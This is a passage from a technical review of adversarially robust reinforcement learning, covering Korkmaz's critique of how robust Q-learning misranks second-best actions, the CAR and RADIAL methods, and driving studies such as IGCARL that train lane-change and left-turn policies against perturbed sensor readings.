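The distortion raises the ordinary loss from 0 to 0.007 but lowers the penalty from −0.72 to −0.90, so at $\kappa = 1$ the wrong values have the lower total loss. The distortion raises B's value in state 1 because B is the best action in state 2, but it only lowers C's value because C is never the best action. In driving, easing off slightly might be an action like C, often second-best and seldom best.

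However, Korkmaz writes the penalty without the floor of $-c$ that SA-DQN includes. With the true values, A already leads by 0.36 at the worst permitted reading, so the policy is both accurate and robust. If $c$ were 0.3, the penalty would already be at its floor and the distortion would only add error, but if $c$ were 1, the distortion would still lower the total loss. The danger is therefore greatest where the actions' true values are close together, as on a half-empty road.

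Korkmaz also proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict when values are linear in the inputs. In state 1, one action is worth more than the other by only a tenth of the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. In state 2, one unit away, the other action is worth more by 0.2. The lines through the true values cross within $\epsilon$ of state 1, so a perturbation within the budget can change the chosen action. Korkmaz restores robustness by raising the best action's value in state 1 from $\epsilon/10$ to 0.8. But lowering the other action's value would also work, so the theorem doesn't show that robustness requires overestimation.

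### A penalty that tolerates near ties

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, designed a penalty that puts less pressure on actions of similar value. Their method, RADIAL, uses bounds on each Q-value over all permitted readings. For the action taken, $a$, and each rival $y$, the penalty is

$$D_y \cdot \max\left(0,\; Q_{\text{high}}(y) - Q_{\text{low}}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_y\right), \qquad D_y = \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big).$$

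If two actions are almost equally good, $D_y$ is close to zero and so is the penalty, because confusing them does little harm. Suppose errors within the budget can change the value of pulling out by up to 3.8 points either way but don't affect the value of staying. At the dangerous 42 m gap, where staying leads by 3.3, the penalty is 3.3 × (3.8 − 1.65) ≈ 7.1. At the safer gap, where pulling out leads by 0.5, it is 0.5 × (3.8 − 0.25) ≈ 1.8.

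The network can reduce this penalty as intended, by making its values less sensitive to the reading. It can also reduce the penalty by widening the lead, since the penalty disappears once the lead reaches twice the largest reduction that the bounds allow, or 7.6 points in this example. RADIAL therefore weakens the incentive to distort values but does not remove it.

### Forcing the second choice

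An ordinary score can't reveal a wrong order among the lower-ranked actions, because a greedy policy only ever takes the first. Korkmaz's test makes the agent take its second-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of states and its first-ranked action in the rest. The measure is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop:

$$P = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score with forced actions}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

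In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), Korkmaz compared SA-DDQN, the Double DQN version of SA-DQN, with ordinary Double DQN on Atari games, averaging over ten episodes. The robust agent lost more performance when forced to take its second-choice action. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's performance drop never exceeded 0.55, even when the test changed its action in a large share of states. At that stage, Korkmaz proposed overestimation only as a hypothesis.

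The 2026 paper added a test that forces the policy to take its last-ranked action. It also covered RADIAL and CAR, a method that trains Q-values to stay constant within the budget. The table shows the drop averaged over all shares of forced actions, from 0% to 100%.

| Game | Robust agent, second choice | Robust agent, last choice | Ordinary agent, second choice | Ordinary agent, last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
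| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the robust agent lost more by taking its second-ranked action than by taking its last-ranked one. Korkmaz concludes that robust training assigns random values to these actions, but if their order were random, the two losses should be about equal on average. A reversed order fits the mechanism above better, because the penalty pushes down the true second-best action, which may end up ranked last. The ordinary agent ranked its actions correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but in Freeway its two losses are too close to tell.

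Misranking explains both the second-choice and the last-choice results. Robust agents might instead have lost more from the second choice because forced actions take an agent into unfamiliar situations, and they recover from these less well. But then they should also have lost more than the ordinary agents from the last choice, and they lost less.

Korkmaz labels the robust figures as state-of-the-art training without naming the method. Separate graphs comparing CAR with ordinary training show the same pattern. Korkmaz's supplementary material covers RADIAL in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, RADIAL lost far more than the ordinary agent from taking its second-choice action, but less from taking its last choice.

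The robust agents also had higher Q-values for their best actions than the ordinary agents did, even though their scores were similar. This suggests overestimation, though comparing the Q-values with the discounted rewards that followed would test this more directly. Earlier researchers had hoped that widening the gap in Q-value between the best action and the rest would reduce overestimation. Korkmaz argues that widening it is safe only if the other actions stay in the same order.

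### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

Robust training may also change which inputs the policy is sensitive to. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated for each game image which small change would most quickly weaken the preferred action. If $g_i$ is that direction for image $i$, the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

combines the directions from $n$ images, and its leading eigenvector is a map of the pixels to which the policy is most consistently sensitive.

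In four Atari games, the SA-DDQN policies still had such pixels, but these were more tightly concentrated than those of ordinary policies and lay in different parts of the image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the sensitivity also varied much more from one moment to the next. But the map always has the same total length, and Korkmaz standardised the sensitivities before plotting them over time. The results therefore show where and when the policy is sensitive, but not whether it is more or less sensitive overall than an ordinary policy. By analogy, a driving policy trained against errors in gap and speed might rely on the other vehicle's lateral position, which the budget did not cover.

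### Why the order could matter in traffic

Nobody appears to have run the second-choice test on a driving policy, so its relevance to traffic can only be inferred. A car that always takes its first choice would be unaffected. However, some driving systems remove options before choosing. AUTO, for example, removes lane changes that would take the car off its planned route.

A safety filter could work in the same way. Suppose it vetoes pulling out because a motorcycle has appeared in the left lane. With accurate values, staying behind the truck is worth 5.4 and braking is worth 5.0, so the car stays behind the truck. With the values distorted by $\kappa = 0.8$, both actions are worth 5.0, and a small error can make the car brake needlessly in front of the traffic behind it. A filter that switches to a fixed emergency manoeuvre, as in the experiments by Kamran and colleagues, avoids this problem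 because it doesn't use the ranking. CARRL's rule for choosing actions has the problem because it compares guaranteed values for every action, so combining it with a robustly trained network could make its choices worse.

### The reply from CAR

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, the 2024 paper that introduced CAR, argues that robustness need not cost anything. Let $Q^*$ be the true Q-function of the best policy for accurate readings, and $B(s)$ the set of permitted readings in state $s$. The consistency assumption is

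$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

This condition requires that no permitted error change which action is best. The policy that is greedy on $Q^*$ then takes the same action whatever the adversary reports, so the adversary can't lower its return. No policy can achieve a higher return under attack than the best policy achieves without one, so this policy is optimal in both cases. $Q^*$ also ranks the suboptimal actions correctly, since it gives every action its true value.

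In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may report only states with the same best action as the true state. They prove that this restriction excludes readings only when the true state is within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of a state where actions tie or $Q^*$ jumps. They consider states this close to a tie or jump rare and estimate their volume at roughly $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

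The lane change doesn't fit that estimate. Suppose the best rule is to pull out when the time-to-collision is above four seconds. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the boundary is a gap of 48 m. Errors of 3 m in the gap and 2 m/s in the speed can put a reading on the wrong side of that boundary when the true gap is within 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 m of it. The assumption fails for every gap between 37 and 59 m, which includes the 42 m gap. If gaps from 0 to 100 m were equally common, it would fail for 22% of them.

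Halving both errors halves this band to 11 m, so its size is proportional to $\epsilon$, not to $\epsilon^d$. This holds in general because the ties form a boundary through the whole space, not a few isolated points. If values change continuously with gap and speed, any path from states where the car should stay to states where it should pull out has to cross a tie. Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP with a figure that has the same problem. It shows a car that may hit a wall because of a GPS error, and close to a wall a small change in position can change the best action.

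The assumption is far more plausible in Atari, where the budget is one brightness step per pixel. A change that small doesn't move the ball, so the best action stays the same. In driving, a range error of 3 m produces an ordinary description of a different traffic situation, in which the best action may be different.

### The largest error instead of the average

The CAR papers attribute ordinary Q-learning's lack of robustness to how it measures error. Q-learning aims for the best policy, so if that policy is also robust, the agents it produces should be too. But ordinary training reduces the average Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its target. This average can be small even when the error is large in very narrow regions.

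For example, suppose a critic is wrong by 4 points in a 1 cm strip every 2 m of gap, enough to reverse the decision, and exact everywhere else. Its average error is only 0.02 points, and with accurate readings the car errs at 0.5% of gaps. But every gap is within a metre of a strip, so an adversary that can shift the reading by up to 3 m can always cause a mistake. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* proves that such cases exist however small the average error is. If the *largest* error is small, the vulnerable states in this one-dimensional setting lie in a band around the true decision boundary. The band's width is $2\epsilon$, which is unavoidable, plus a term that shrinks with the largest error.

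This argument is much weaker for random noise. A reading with a random error of a few metres would land in one of the strips about 0.5% of the time, no more often than an accurate reading does.

CAR's loss compares each target, computed from the true next state, with the Q-value at the worst permitted reading, and gives more weight to larger errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e_i, \qquad e_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \big|\,y_i - Q(\hat s, a_i)\,\big|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

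As $\lambda$ approaches zero, only the largest error in the batch counts. With a very large $\lambda$, all errors count equally.

The loss has no term for the lead of the best action, but it distorts values wherever the consistency assumption fails. Return to the buffer with two states, one where pulling out is worth 2.1 and one where it is worth 5.9, each within the other's budget. CAR asks for both values at both readings, so the network has to settle on one value, $q$. If the second state is $r$ times as common and the errors count in proportion to frequency, the largest weighted error is smallest where

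$$q - 2.1 = r\,(5.9 - q).$$

When the two states are equally common, $q$ is 4.0, which is wrong in both. Staying is worth 5.4, so the car stays in both states until $r$ exceeds 3.3/0.5 = 6.6. If training had minimised the average error, the car would have learned to pull out in both as soon as the safer gap was the more common one. Minimising the largest error makes the car more careful here, but it also makes the learned values inaccurate.

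The 2024 experiments varied the weighting. The table gives average scores under a ten-step gradient attack of one brightness step.

| Training loss | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at the true state | 27 | 0 |
| Error at the worst reading, equal weights | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Error at the worst reading, more weight on large errors ($\lambda = 1$) | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Error at the worst reading, largest in the batch only | 1,289 | 24,540 |

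Most of the robustness comes from searching for the worst reading. Giving more weight to large errors improves robustness further, but training only on the largest errors leaves most of the batch unused and does worse than weighting all errors equally.

### Weighing the two sides

CAR's clean and attacked scores were almost identical in all four Atari games when the attack could change each pixel by one brightness step, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues found that the two scores diverged under stronger attacks. In RoadRunner, CAR scored 49,398 on clean images and 28,588 when the attack could change each pixel by three steps. RADIAL's clean score was lower, at 46,224, but it still scored 42,162 under the same attack.

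Robust training doesn't always lower clean performance. Zhang and colleagues reported that it noticeably improved performance without an adversary in several of their environments. In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, the SA-DQN version trained with bounds beat plain DQN on clean RoadRunner images (46,372 against 41,492) but scored lower than DQN in BankHeist and Freeway, as it had in 2020. CAR did better than DQN in RoadRunner and BankHeist and slightly worse in Freeway. The robust agents started from a trained DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps, which may account for part of their gains.

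None of these scores refutes Korkmaz, because clean performance depends only on the agent's first choice. An agent can play better than before and still rank its second and last choices in the wrong order. The CAR theorem doesn't refute Korkmaz either, because it describes a network that has learned $Q^*$ exactly, while Korkmaz found misranking in trained CAR agents. CAR has no lead-widening penalty, so that can't be the cause of its misranking. One possible cause is a lack of data. By the end of CAR's training only 1% of actions were random, so errors in the values of lower-ranked actions received little correction.

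The two sides partly agree. The 2024 CAR paper reports that the clean scores of SA-DQN and WocaR in BankHeist, and of RADIAL in RoadRunner, tended to fall during training. It attributes the decline to robustness objectives that diverge from the ordinary loss and so train the agents to take suboptimal actions.

Korkmaz's experiments all used Atari games. The tests of CAR used Atari and, for a PPO version, simulated robots with continuous actions. A driving simulator would allow a more precise test than the games did. Researchers could save a traffic situation, run it once for each available action, let the policy then continue normally, and compare the resulting returns with the network's ranking of the actions.

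## How do driving policies trained against an adversary perform?

Driving researchers have mostly built their own adversarial methods instead of using SA-DQN or CAR. Their policies take the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as input, not game images, so a perturbation changes a gap or a speed. Much of this work comes from Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and various co-authors, who run their tests in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

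### From lane changes to intersections

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a policy to choose between keeping lane, going left and going right, while a standard car-following model controlled the speed. During training, a search finds the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities. The size of this change, $c$, enters the critic's target:

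$$y = r + \gamma\left[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big) - \lambda c\right]$$

EneAD's penalty appears in the same place, but it compares the policy's action with a recorded one. Here $c$ compares the policy's responses to an accurate and a perturbed reading of the same traffic, so it does limit how much the response changes with the reading. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ to keep $c$ below 0.0001.

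In the tests, every policy received perturbed readings. The collision figures appear to be per ten episodes.

| Policy | Change in action probabilities, normal traffic | Average speed, normal traffic (m/s) | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.00053 | 25.0 | 2.50 | 6.05 |
| PPO | 0.00654 | 22.2 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| SAC | 0.00120 | 26.3 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
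| With the constraint | 0.00007 | 26.1 | 0.55 | 1.40 |

The constraint made the actions far more stable, but stability did not reliably predict safety. PPO's action probabilities changed twelve times as much as DQN's, yet PPO crashed about one-eighth as often, perhaps because it drove more slowly. The experiment also can't show how much the constraint contributed, because the same algorithm without it failed to learn at all.

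He and Lv (2023), in *Towards safe autonomous driving*, again limited how far an adversary could change a lane-change policy. He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the search with a neural network that learns to perturb the readings and the simulated dynamics. They added a safety mask, a set of rules that forbids actions such as accelerating or changing lane when another vehicle is too close. The resulting policy had no collisions in any highway test, but the policies it was compared with had no mask. The mask also receives the unperturbed state, according to the method's description. If it did so during the attacks, it could prevent crashes however badly the policy misread the traffic.

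The same tests are more informative about the 2022 method, which had not trained with the new adversary. In normal traffic, its collisions per ten episodes rose only from 0.70 to 0.74 under attack, while PPO's rose from 1.32 to 9.02 and SAC's from 0.28 to 4.14. With accurate readings, however, SAC was safer than the 2022 method, especially in dense traffic, where it had 0.72 collisions per ten episodes and the 2022 method had 2.18.

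A small real vehicle then drove across an empty 8 by 8 m laboratory space. When the attack began halfway, every SAC policy turned off course, as did one of the five policies from the 2022 method. All five policies with the new training kept going straight. In the example He, Huang and Lv report, the policy chose to accelerate with a probability of almost 100% before and during the attack. Accelerating is the right choice in an empty room, but a policy that always accelerated would also have passed this test.

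In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024), the attacker tries to cause safety violations such as collisions, rather than to change the action as much as possible, as earlier attackers did. The driving policy has to keep both its actions and its safety cost within limits under attack. This defence-aware method became the main baseline for later work. Other work trains several cars together. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* does this with adversarial samples and gradually increasing noise, and reports success rates above 70% for merging from a ramp.

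He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, moved to continuous actions and compared two settings. At an intersection, the attack cut PPO's success rate from 80% to 35% and SAC's from 95% to 14%, while their new method's fell from 98% to 88%. On a ramp, PPO succeeded 77% of the time with or without the attack, and the new method's success rate fell from 88% to 87%. The attack changed PPO's policy by the same amount in both settings, 0.17 on their scale, but lowered its success rate only at the intersection, where the timing was tighter.

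### An adversary rewarded only for collisions

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier adversaries, including the defence-aware one, optimise each step separately. A slight change in acceleration may do no immediate harm but leave the car in the wrong place several seconds later. A steady error of 0.5 m/s² puts a car about 6 m out of position after five seconds, more than its own length.

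The IGCARL paper also argues against adversaries that simply minimise the driver's reward. In its experiments, the driver earns its speed divided by 15 m/s at every step and loses 1 point for a collision. Slowing from 13 to 5.5 m/s for two steps therefore reduces its reward by as much as the collision penalty, so an adversary with the opposite reward could settle for slowing the car instead of causing a collision. IGCARL's adversary receives 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise, and it learns by SAC to plan over many steps. At each step it chooses a target acceleration for the car, and the program searches within the perturbation budget for a reading that brings the policy's acceleration close to that target.

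The driving agent trains against this adversary under two constraints:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_1 \le \epsilon_1, \quad C_2 \le \epsilon_2,$$

$$C_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{i \in \{1,2\}} Q_i^{\text{adv}}\big(o, \pi(o)\big)\right], \qquad C_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\big\|^2\right].$$

Here $o$ is the accurate observation, $o'$ is the perturbed one, and $Q^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's Q-function. The adversary is rewarded only for collisions, so its Q-value for an action is roughly the discounted chance that the car will crash after taking that action. The match isn't exact because SAC adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The first constraint keeps this risk low when the observation is accurate. Fan and colleagues include it because a policy that trains under constant attack can forget how to respond to accurate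 observations. The second constraint keeps the car's acceleration similar under accurate and perturbed observations.

Both limits are 0.01. The second constraint therefore permits a typical difference of 0.1 between the two actions, or 0.76 m/s² if the network's output runs from −1 to 1.

To enforce the limits, the program gives each constraint a multiplier, which works like an adjustable price. The actor maximises

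$$\min_{j \in \{1,2\}} Q_j(o,a) - \lambda_1 (C_1 - \epsilon_1) - \lambda_2 (C_2 - \epsilon_2),$$

and after each update the prices change according to

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha_\lambda (C_k - \epsilon_k)\big), \qquad \alpha_\lambda = 0.00005.$$

A price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, at most to zero, while it stays within it.

The constraint multipliers rise slowly. The 3,000 training episodes have at most 30 steps each, so one update per step would give at most 90,000 updates. If the collision risk stayed 0.1 above its limit throughout, $\lambda_1$ would climb from zero to 0.45. Raising the risk by another 0.1 would then lower the actor's objective by 0.045 points through the constraint. The same increase already lowers the ordinary Q-value by about 0.9 points when ten steps at 13 m/s remain, since a crash forfeits the reward from the rest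 of the episode. The constraint on collision risk may therefore add little to what training under attack achieves alone. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with an example scene but don't give success rates for versions without it.

### The unprotected left turn

The test is a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO. The car controls only its acceleration, and it succeeds if it reaches its target lane without a collision. Each evaluation covers 200 episodes. The comparison includes FNI and SAC with a safety constraint, both designed for safe driving with accurate readings. The table gives success rates in percent, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

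| Method | No perturbation | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC with safety constraint | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| Defence-aware method | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

At the largest budget, the methods that had not trained under attack nearly always failed, while IGCARL succeeded in seven of every eight attempts. It was only slightly slower than the others, at 12.6 m/s without perturbation compared with 13.1 m/s for SAC. The paper reports a relative improvement of at least 27.9% over the best earlier method; at $\epsilon$ = 0.05, the difference is 19 percentage points. At $\epsilon$ = 0.01, plain SAC did slightly better than IGCARL.

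The two adversarially trained methods did better with a perturbation budget of 0.05 than with one of 0.03. The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so an ideal adversary would do at least as much damage to the same policy with it. Perhaps the adversary learned a poor strategy at 0.05, or each column shows policies trained separately for that budget. In either case, the 87.2% success rate was measured against one learned adversary and doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

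TD3's success rate without perturbation is also reported inconsistently, as above 90% in the text but 74.4% in the table. When Fan and colleagues perturbed five sampled observations in the direction to which the policy was most sensitive, TD3's actions were the most stable of all the baselines. It still failed almost completely against the adversary, and they conclude that local smoothness doesn't guarantee robustness. TD3 was already the worst driver before any attack, which weakens the comparison, but that alone can't explain a fall from 74% to 5%. Small changes at each step can add up, and the five observations may have missed the moments when a perturbation does the most harm.

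### Attacks at a few dangerous moments

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group argues that constant attack is unrealistic and makes training worse because the agent rarely sees accurate readings. Their new adversary can perturb at most 5 of the 30 steps, so it must learn when to act as well as what to aim for. Wei and colleagues call the method CARRL, but it is unrelated to Everett and colleagues' action rule of the same name, so "criticality-aware training" is a clearer name.

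Limiting the attacks leaves little attack data for training. If an episode lasts all 30 steps, at most one experience in six comes from an attack. The program therefore keeps two replay buffers, one for accurate readings and one for perturbed readings, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Training then uses each attack experience at least five times as often as an ordinary one.

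The policy also has a consistency constraint, which applies only to the attacked experiences:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\big)\right] \le 0.1$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the action probabilities differ between the accurate reading $s$ and the perturbed reading $\tilde s$. A multiplier enforces the limit, as in IGCARL. Ordinary experiences have no perturbed reading to compare, so including them would only dilute the average.

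The critic takes the perturbed state as input but computes its target from the accurate next state. As with random noise, this assumes that the sensors will be accurate at the next step. If the adversary uses its five attacks in a row, the target leaves out the effect of the remaining attacks.

Wei and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each seed on 500 left turns. These are the collision rates in percent, with at most five perturbed steps per episode:

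| Method | No perturbation | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | $\epsilon$ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| SAC | 10.8 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| TD3 | 12.7 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| SAC with safety constraint | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| FNI | 0 | 56.3 | 76.7 | 87.3 |
| Defence-aware method | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 |
| Criticality-aware training | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 |

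Five well-timed perturbations made PPO crash in more than 80% of attempts. Criticality-aware training kept the collision rate below 5% up to a budget of 0.05, but at 0.07 the car crashed in more than a third of attempts. The "at least 22.66%" in the abstract is the percentage-point difference from the best baseline at 0.07, so it isn't comparable with the 27.9% reported for IGCARL.

The safer car was also slower, averaging 10.98 m/s without perturbation, 15% less than PPO's 12.97 m/s. Wei and colleagues regard this as a justified trade-off. But none of the baselines drove that slowly with accurate readings, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of robust training from the benefit of driving slower. The two buffers may contribute to the caution, because a critic trained on data where attacks are at least three times as frequent as in a full-length episode will overestimate how often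 an apparently safe gap is a false reading.

The same baselines performed differently in the two studies. Without perturbation, the defence-aware method succeeded in 98.5% of left turns in the IGCARL experiments but only 81.7% in the second study, while SAC's success rate fell from 100% to 89.2%. Since these runs involved no attack, the differences must come from the training, the settings or the simulated traffic. The two studies' results therefore can't be combined into one ranking. The second study also doesn't include IGCARL as a baseline, so it remains unclear whether IGCARL or the second study's own method is better.

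### How large is an epsilon of 0.05?

A budget is only meaningful in physical units if the scaling of the inputs is known, and neither study states it. Wei and colleagues do give a sensing range of 200 m and a top speed of 15 m/s. If the program divides distances and speeds by these figures, the budgets correspond to the following errors:

| $\epsilon$ | Error in distance (m) | Error in speed (m/s) |
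|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.07 | 14 | 1.05 |

If the inputs are in plain metres instead, 0.05 means 5 cm. Errors that small would be unlikely to make a trained SAC policy fail 93% of the time, so the inputs are probably scaled in a similar way, though the exact factors may differ.

With this conversion, the distance errors are too large and the speed errors rather small. The formula that Sun and colleagues use for human range perception gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 m at 42 m, so a 10 m error there would be nearly seven standard deviations. At 150 m it would be only two, but the vehicles that matter at an intersection are usually close. The lane-change example had errors of 3 m and 2 m/s, which correspond to 0.015 for distance and 0.13 for speed, so its speed error exceeds every budget tested. A fixed budget also doesn't grow with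 distance as range errors do, and it lets the adversary push all the inputs to their limits at once.

The smallest budget, a 2 m error, looks the most realistic for distance. At that budget, plain SAC still completed 99.2% of its left turns, while PPO completed 41.3%. If the conversion is right, then for errors of that size the choice of ordinary learning algorithm mattered more than adversarial training did.

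The 2022 lane-change study is easier to convert because it lists its inputs in metres and metres per second. Its adversary can multiply each input by any factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so a speed of 34 m/s can appear as 27.2 m/s, and a gap of 42 m as 50.4 m. An error of 8.4 m would be rare at that distance. The adversary can also add up to 0.05 to each input, which hardly matters if the inputs are unscaled.

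But the notation suggests that one factor multiplies every input, including the car's own speed. In the lane-change example, a factor of 1.2 raises the gap from 42 to 50.4 m and the closing speed from 12 to 14.4 m/s, so the time-to-collision stays at 3.5 seconds. Such an adversary can't make a fast vehicle look slow relative to the car, which is the error that matters most when pulling out. Its perturbations resemble the errors of a badly calibrated system more than ordinary perception noise.

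### Adversaries the policy has not met

A policy can adapt to the particular adversary it trained against, so a fair test needs an unfamiliar one. The 2022 method passed one such test, against the neural network introduced in 2023. In the later comparisons, however, the new method has an advantage. IGCARL trained with the kind of adversary used in the test, and the defence-aware method did not. The same is true of criticality-aware training. This familiarity may explain some of the gap between the old and new methods.

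Wei and colleagues partly address the problem by removing the limit of five attacks. They compare criticality-aware training with the defence-aware method and with a version of their own method trained under constant attack. Criticality-aware training had a 26.83% lower collision rate than that version, but a 6.5% lower success rate. More episodes must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn, so the policy apparently coped with the unfamiliar attack partly by waiting. The adversary still belonged to the same family, with the same reward and way of choosing a reading.

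Both studies also varied the traffic density. In both denser and lighter traffic, criticality-aware training beat the best baseline by at least 26.5 points in success rate, and IGCARL led the defence-aware method by about 10 points at $\epsilon$ = 0.05. These results show that the policies hadn't merely memorised one flow of traffic, but the tests still used a familiar type of adversary.

A harder test would freeze the finished policy, train several new adversaries against it from different starting points and with different algorithms, and report the worst result. Neither study describes such a test. Fan and colleagues tried perturbations that involved no learned adversary, including random ones, and IGCARL's actions changed little. But they measured only the change in acceleration, not whether the car crashed. PPO's results on the ramp and at the intersection show how much the outcome can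 vary for the same change in actions.

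## Does a smoother policy fail less often under ordinary noise?

TD3 had the steadiest actions among the baselines in the left-turn tests, but it failed almost every time against the adversary. Ordinary sensing errors aren't chosen to exploit a policy's weak points, so steadier actions might help more against them. Whether a smoother policy fails less often depends on the kind of smoothness and the kind of error.

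### Three kinds of smoothness

Smoothness can describe the value function, the policy or the drive itself. A smooth value function changes gradually from one traffic situation to the next. A smooth policy takes similar actions in similar situations (spatial smoothness). During a smooth drive, the action changes gradually from one moment to the next (temporal smoothness).

Lipschitz penalties on critics encourage a smooth value function, but that doesn't make the actions smooth. A greedy policy still switches abruptly from one action to another when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, however flat the values are.

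Spatial and temporal smoothness are linked by an equation that Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) use in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*. If $\pi$ gives one action for each state, the chain rule of calculus yields

$$\dot a = \nabla_s \pi(s)\,\dot s,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. The action changes quickly if the policy is steep, if the traffic situation changes quickly, or both. Now let the policy act on readings $o_t = s_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the sensing error at step $t$. From one step to the next, the action changes by about

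$$a_{t+1} - a_t \approx \nabla_s\pi \cdot \big[(s_{t+1} - s_t) + (e_{t+1} - e_t)\big].$$

Only the change in the error appears here. If the two errors are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and a steep policy turns that difference into jerk. If the detector instead places a vehicle 3 m too far back for several seconds, the two errors cancel and the ride is smooth, even though every action responds to the wrong gap. Jerk therefore reveals fluctuating errors but does not reveal lasting ones.

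A decision to change lane can't vary gradually in the way that steering and braking can. The nearest equivalent is a probability that varies gradually, which can make things worse. Suppose an abrupt policy pulls out whenever the time-to-collision is above four seconds, while a smoother one pulls out with a probability that rises evenly from 0 at three seconds to 1 at five. A car starts to consider the manoeuvre at 3.5 seconds, reads everything correctly and decides ten times a second. The abrupt policy would keep it in its lane. The smoother policy pulls out with probability 25% at the first step, 20% at the next and so on, which gives a 56% chance that the car pulls out before the time-to-collision reaches three seconds.

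### What a gentler slope costs

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s, and its braking depends only on the reported gap. Braking rises linearly from zero at 30 m to 8 m/s² at 26 m, and stays there as the gap closes. The slope is 2 m/s² per metre, so a sensor error of 0.5 m within this range changes the braking by 1 m/s². Halving the slope halves that change to 0.5 m/s², but braking then takes 8 m to reach full strength, so it either starts 4 m earlier, at 34 m, or reaches full strength 4 m later, at 22 m.

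The long ramp affects safety by adding 2 m to the stopping distance. The brakes have to remove $v^2/2 = 200$ m²/s² of kinetic energy per kilogram, and full braking removes 8 m²/s² per metre. The short ramp removes 16 m²/s² over its 4 m, so the car needs another 23 m at full braking and stops after 27 m. The long ramp removes 32 m²/s² over its 8 m, so the car needs another 21 m and stops after 29 m.

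| Braking ramp (reported gap) | Jitter from a 0.5 m error (m/s²) | Outcome with accurate readings | Outcome if the gap is always overstated by 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m to 26 m | 1.0 | Stops 3 m short | Stops just as it touches |
| 34 m to 26 m | 0.5 | Stops 5 m short | Stops 2 m short |
| 30 m to 22 m | 0.5 | Stops 1 m short | Hits the queue at 5.7 m/s |

The two gentle policies are equally smooth, but one is safer than the steep policy and the other is more dangerous. A constant error of 3 m moves the whole braking manoeuvre 3 m closer to the queue, whatever the policy's slope. The safety margin comes from braking early, which a steep policy could also do.

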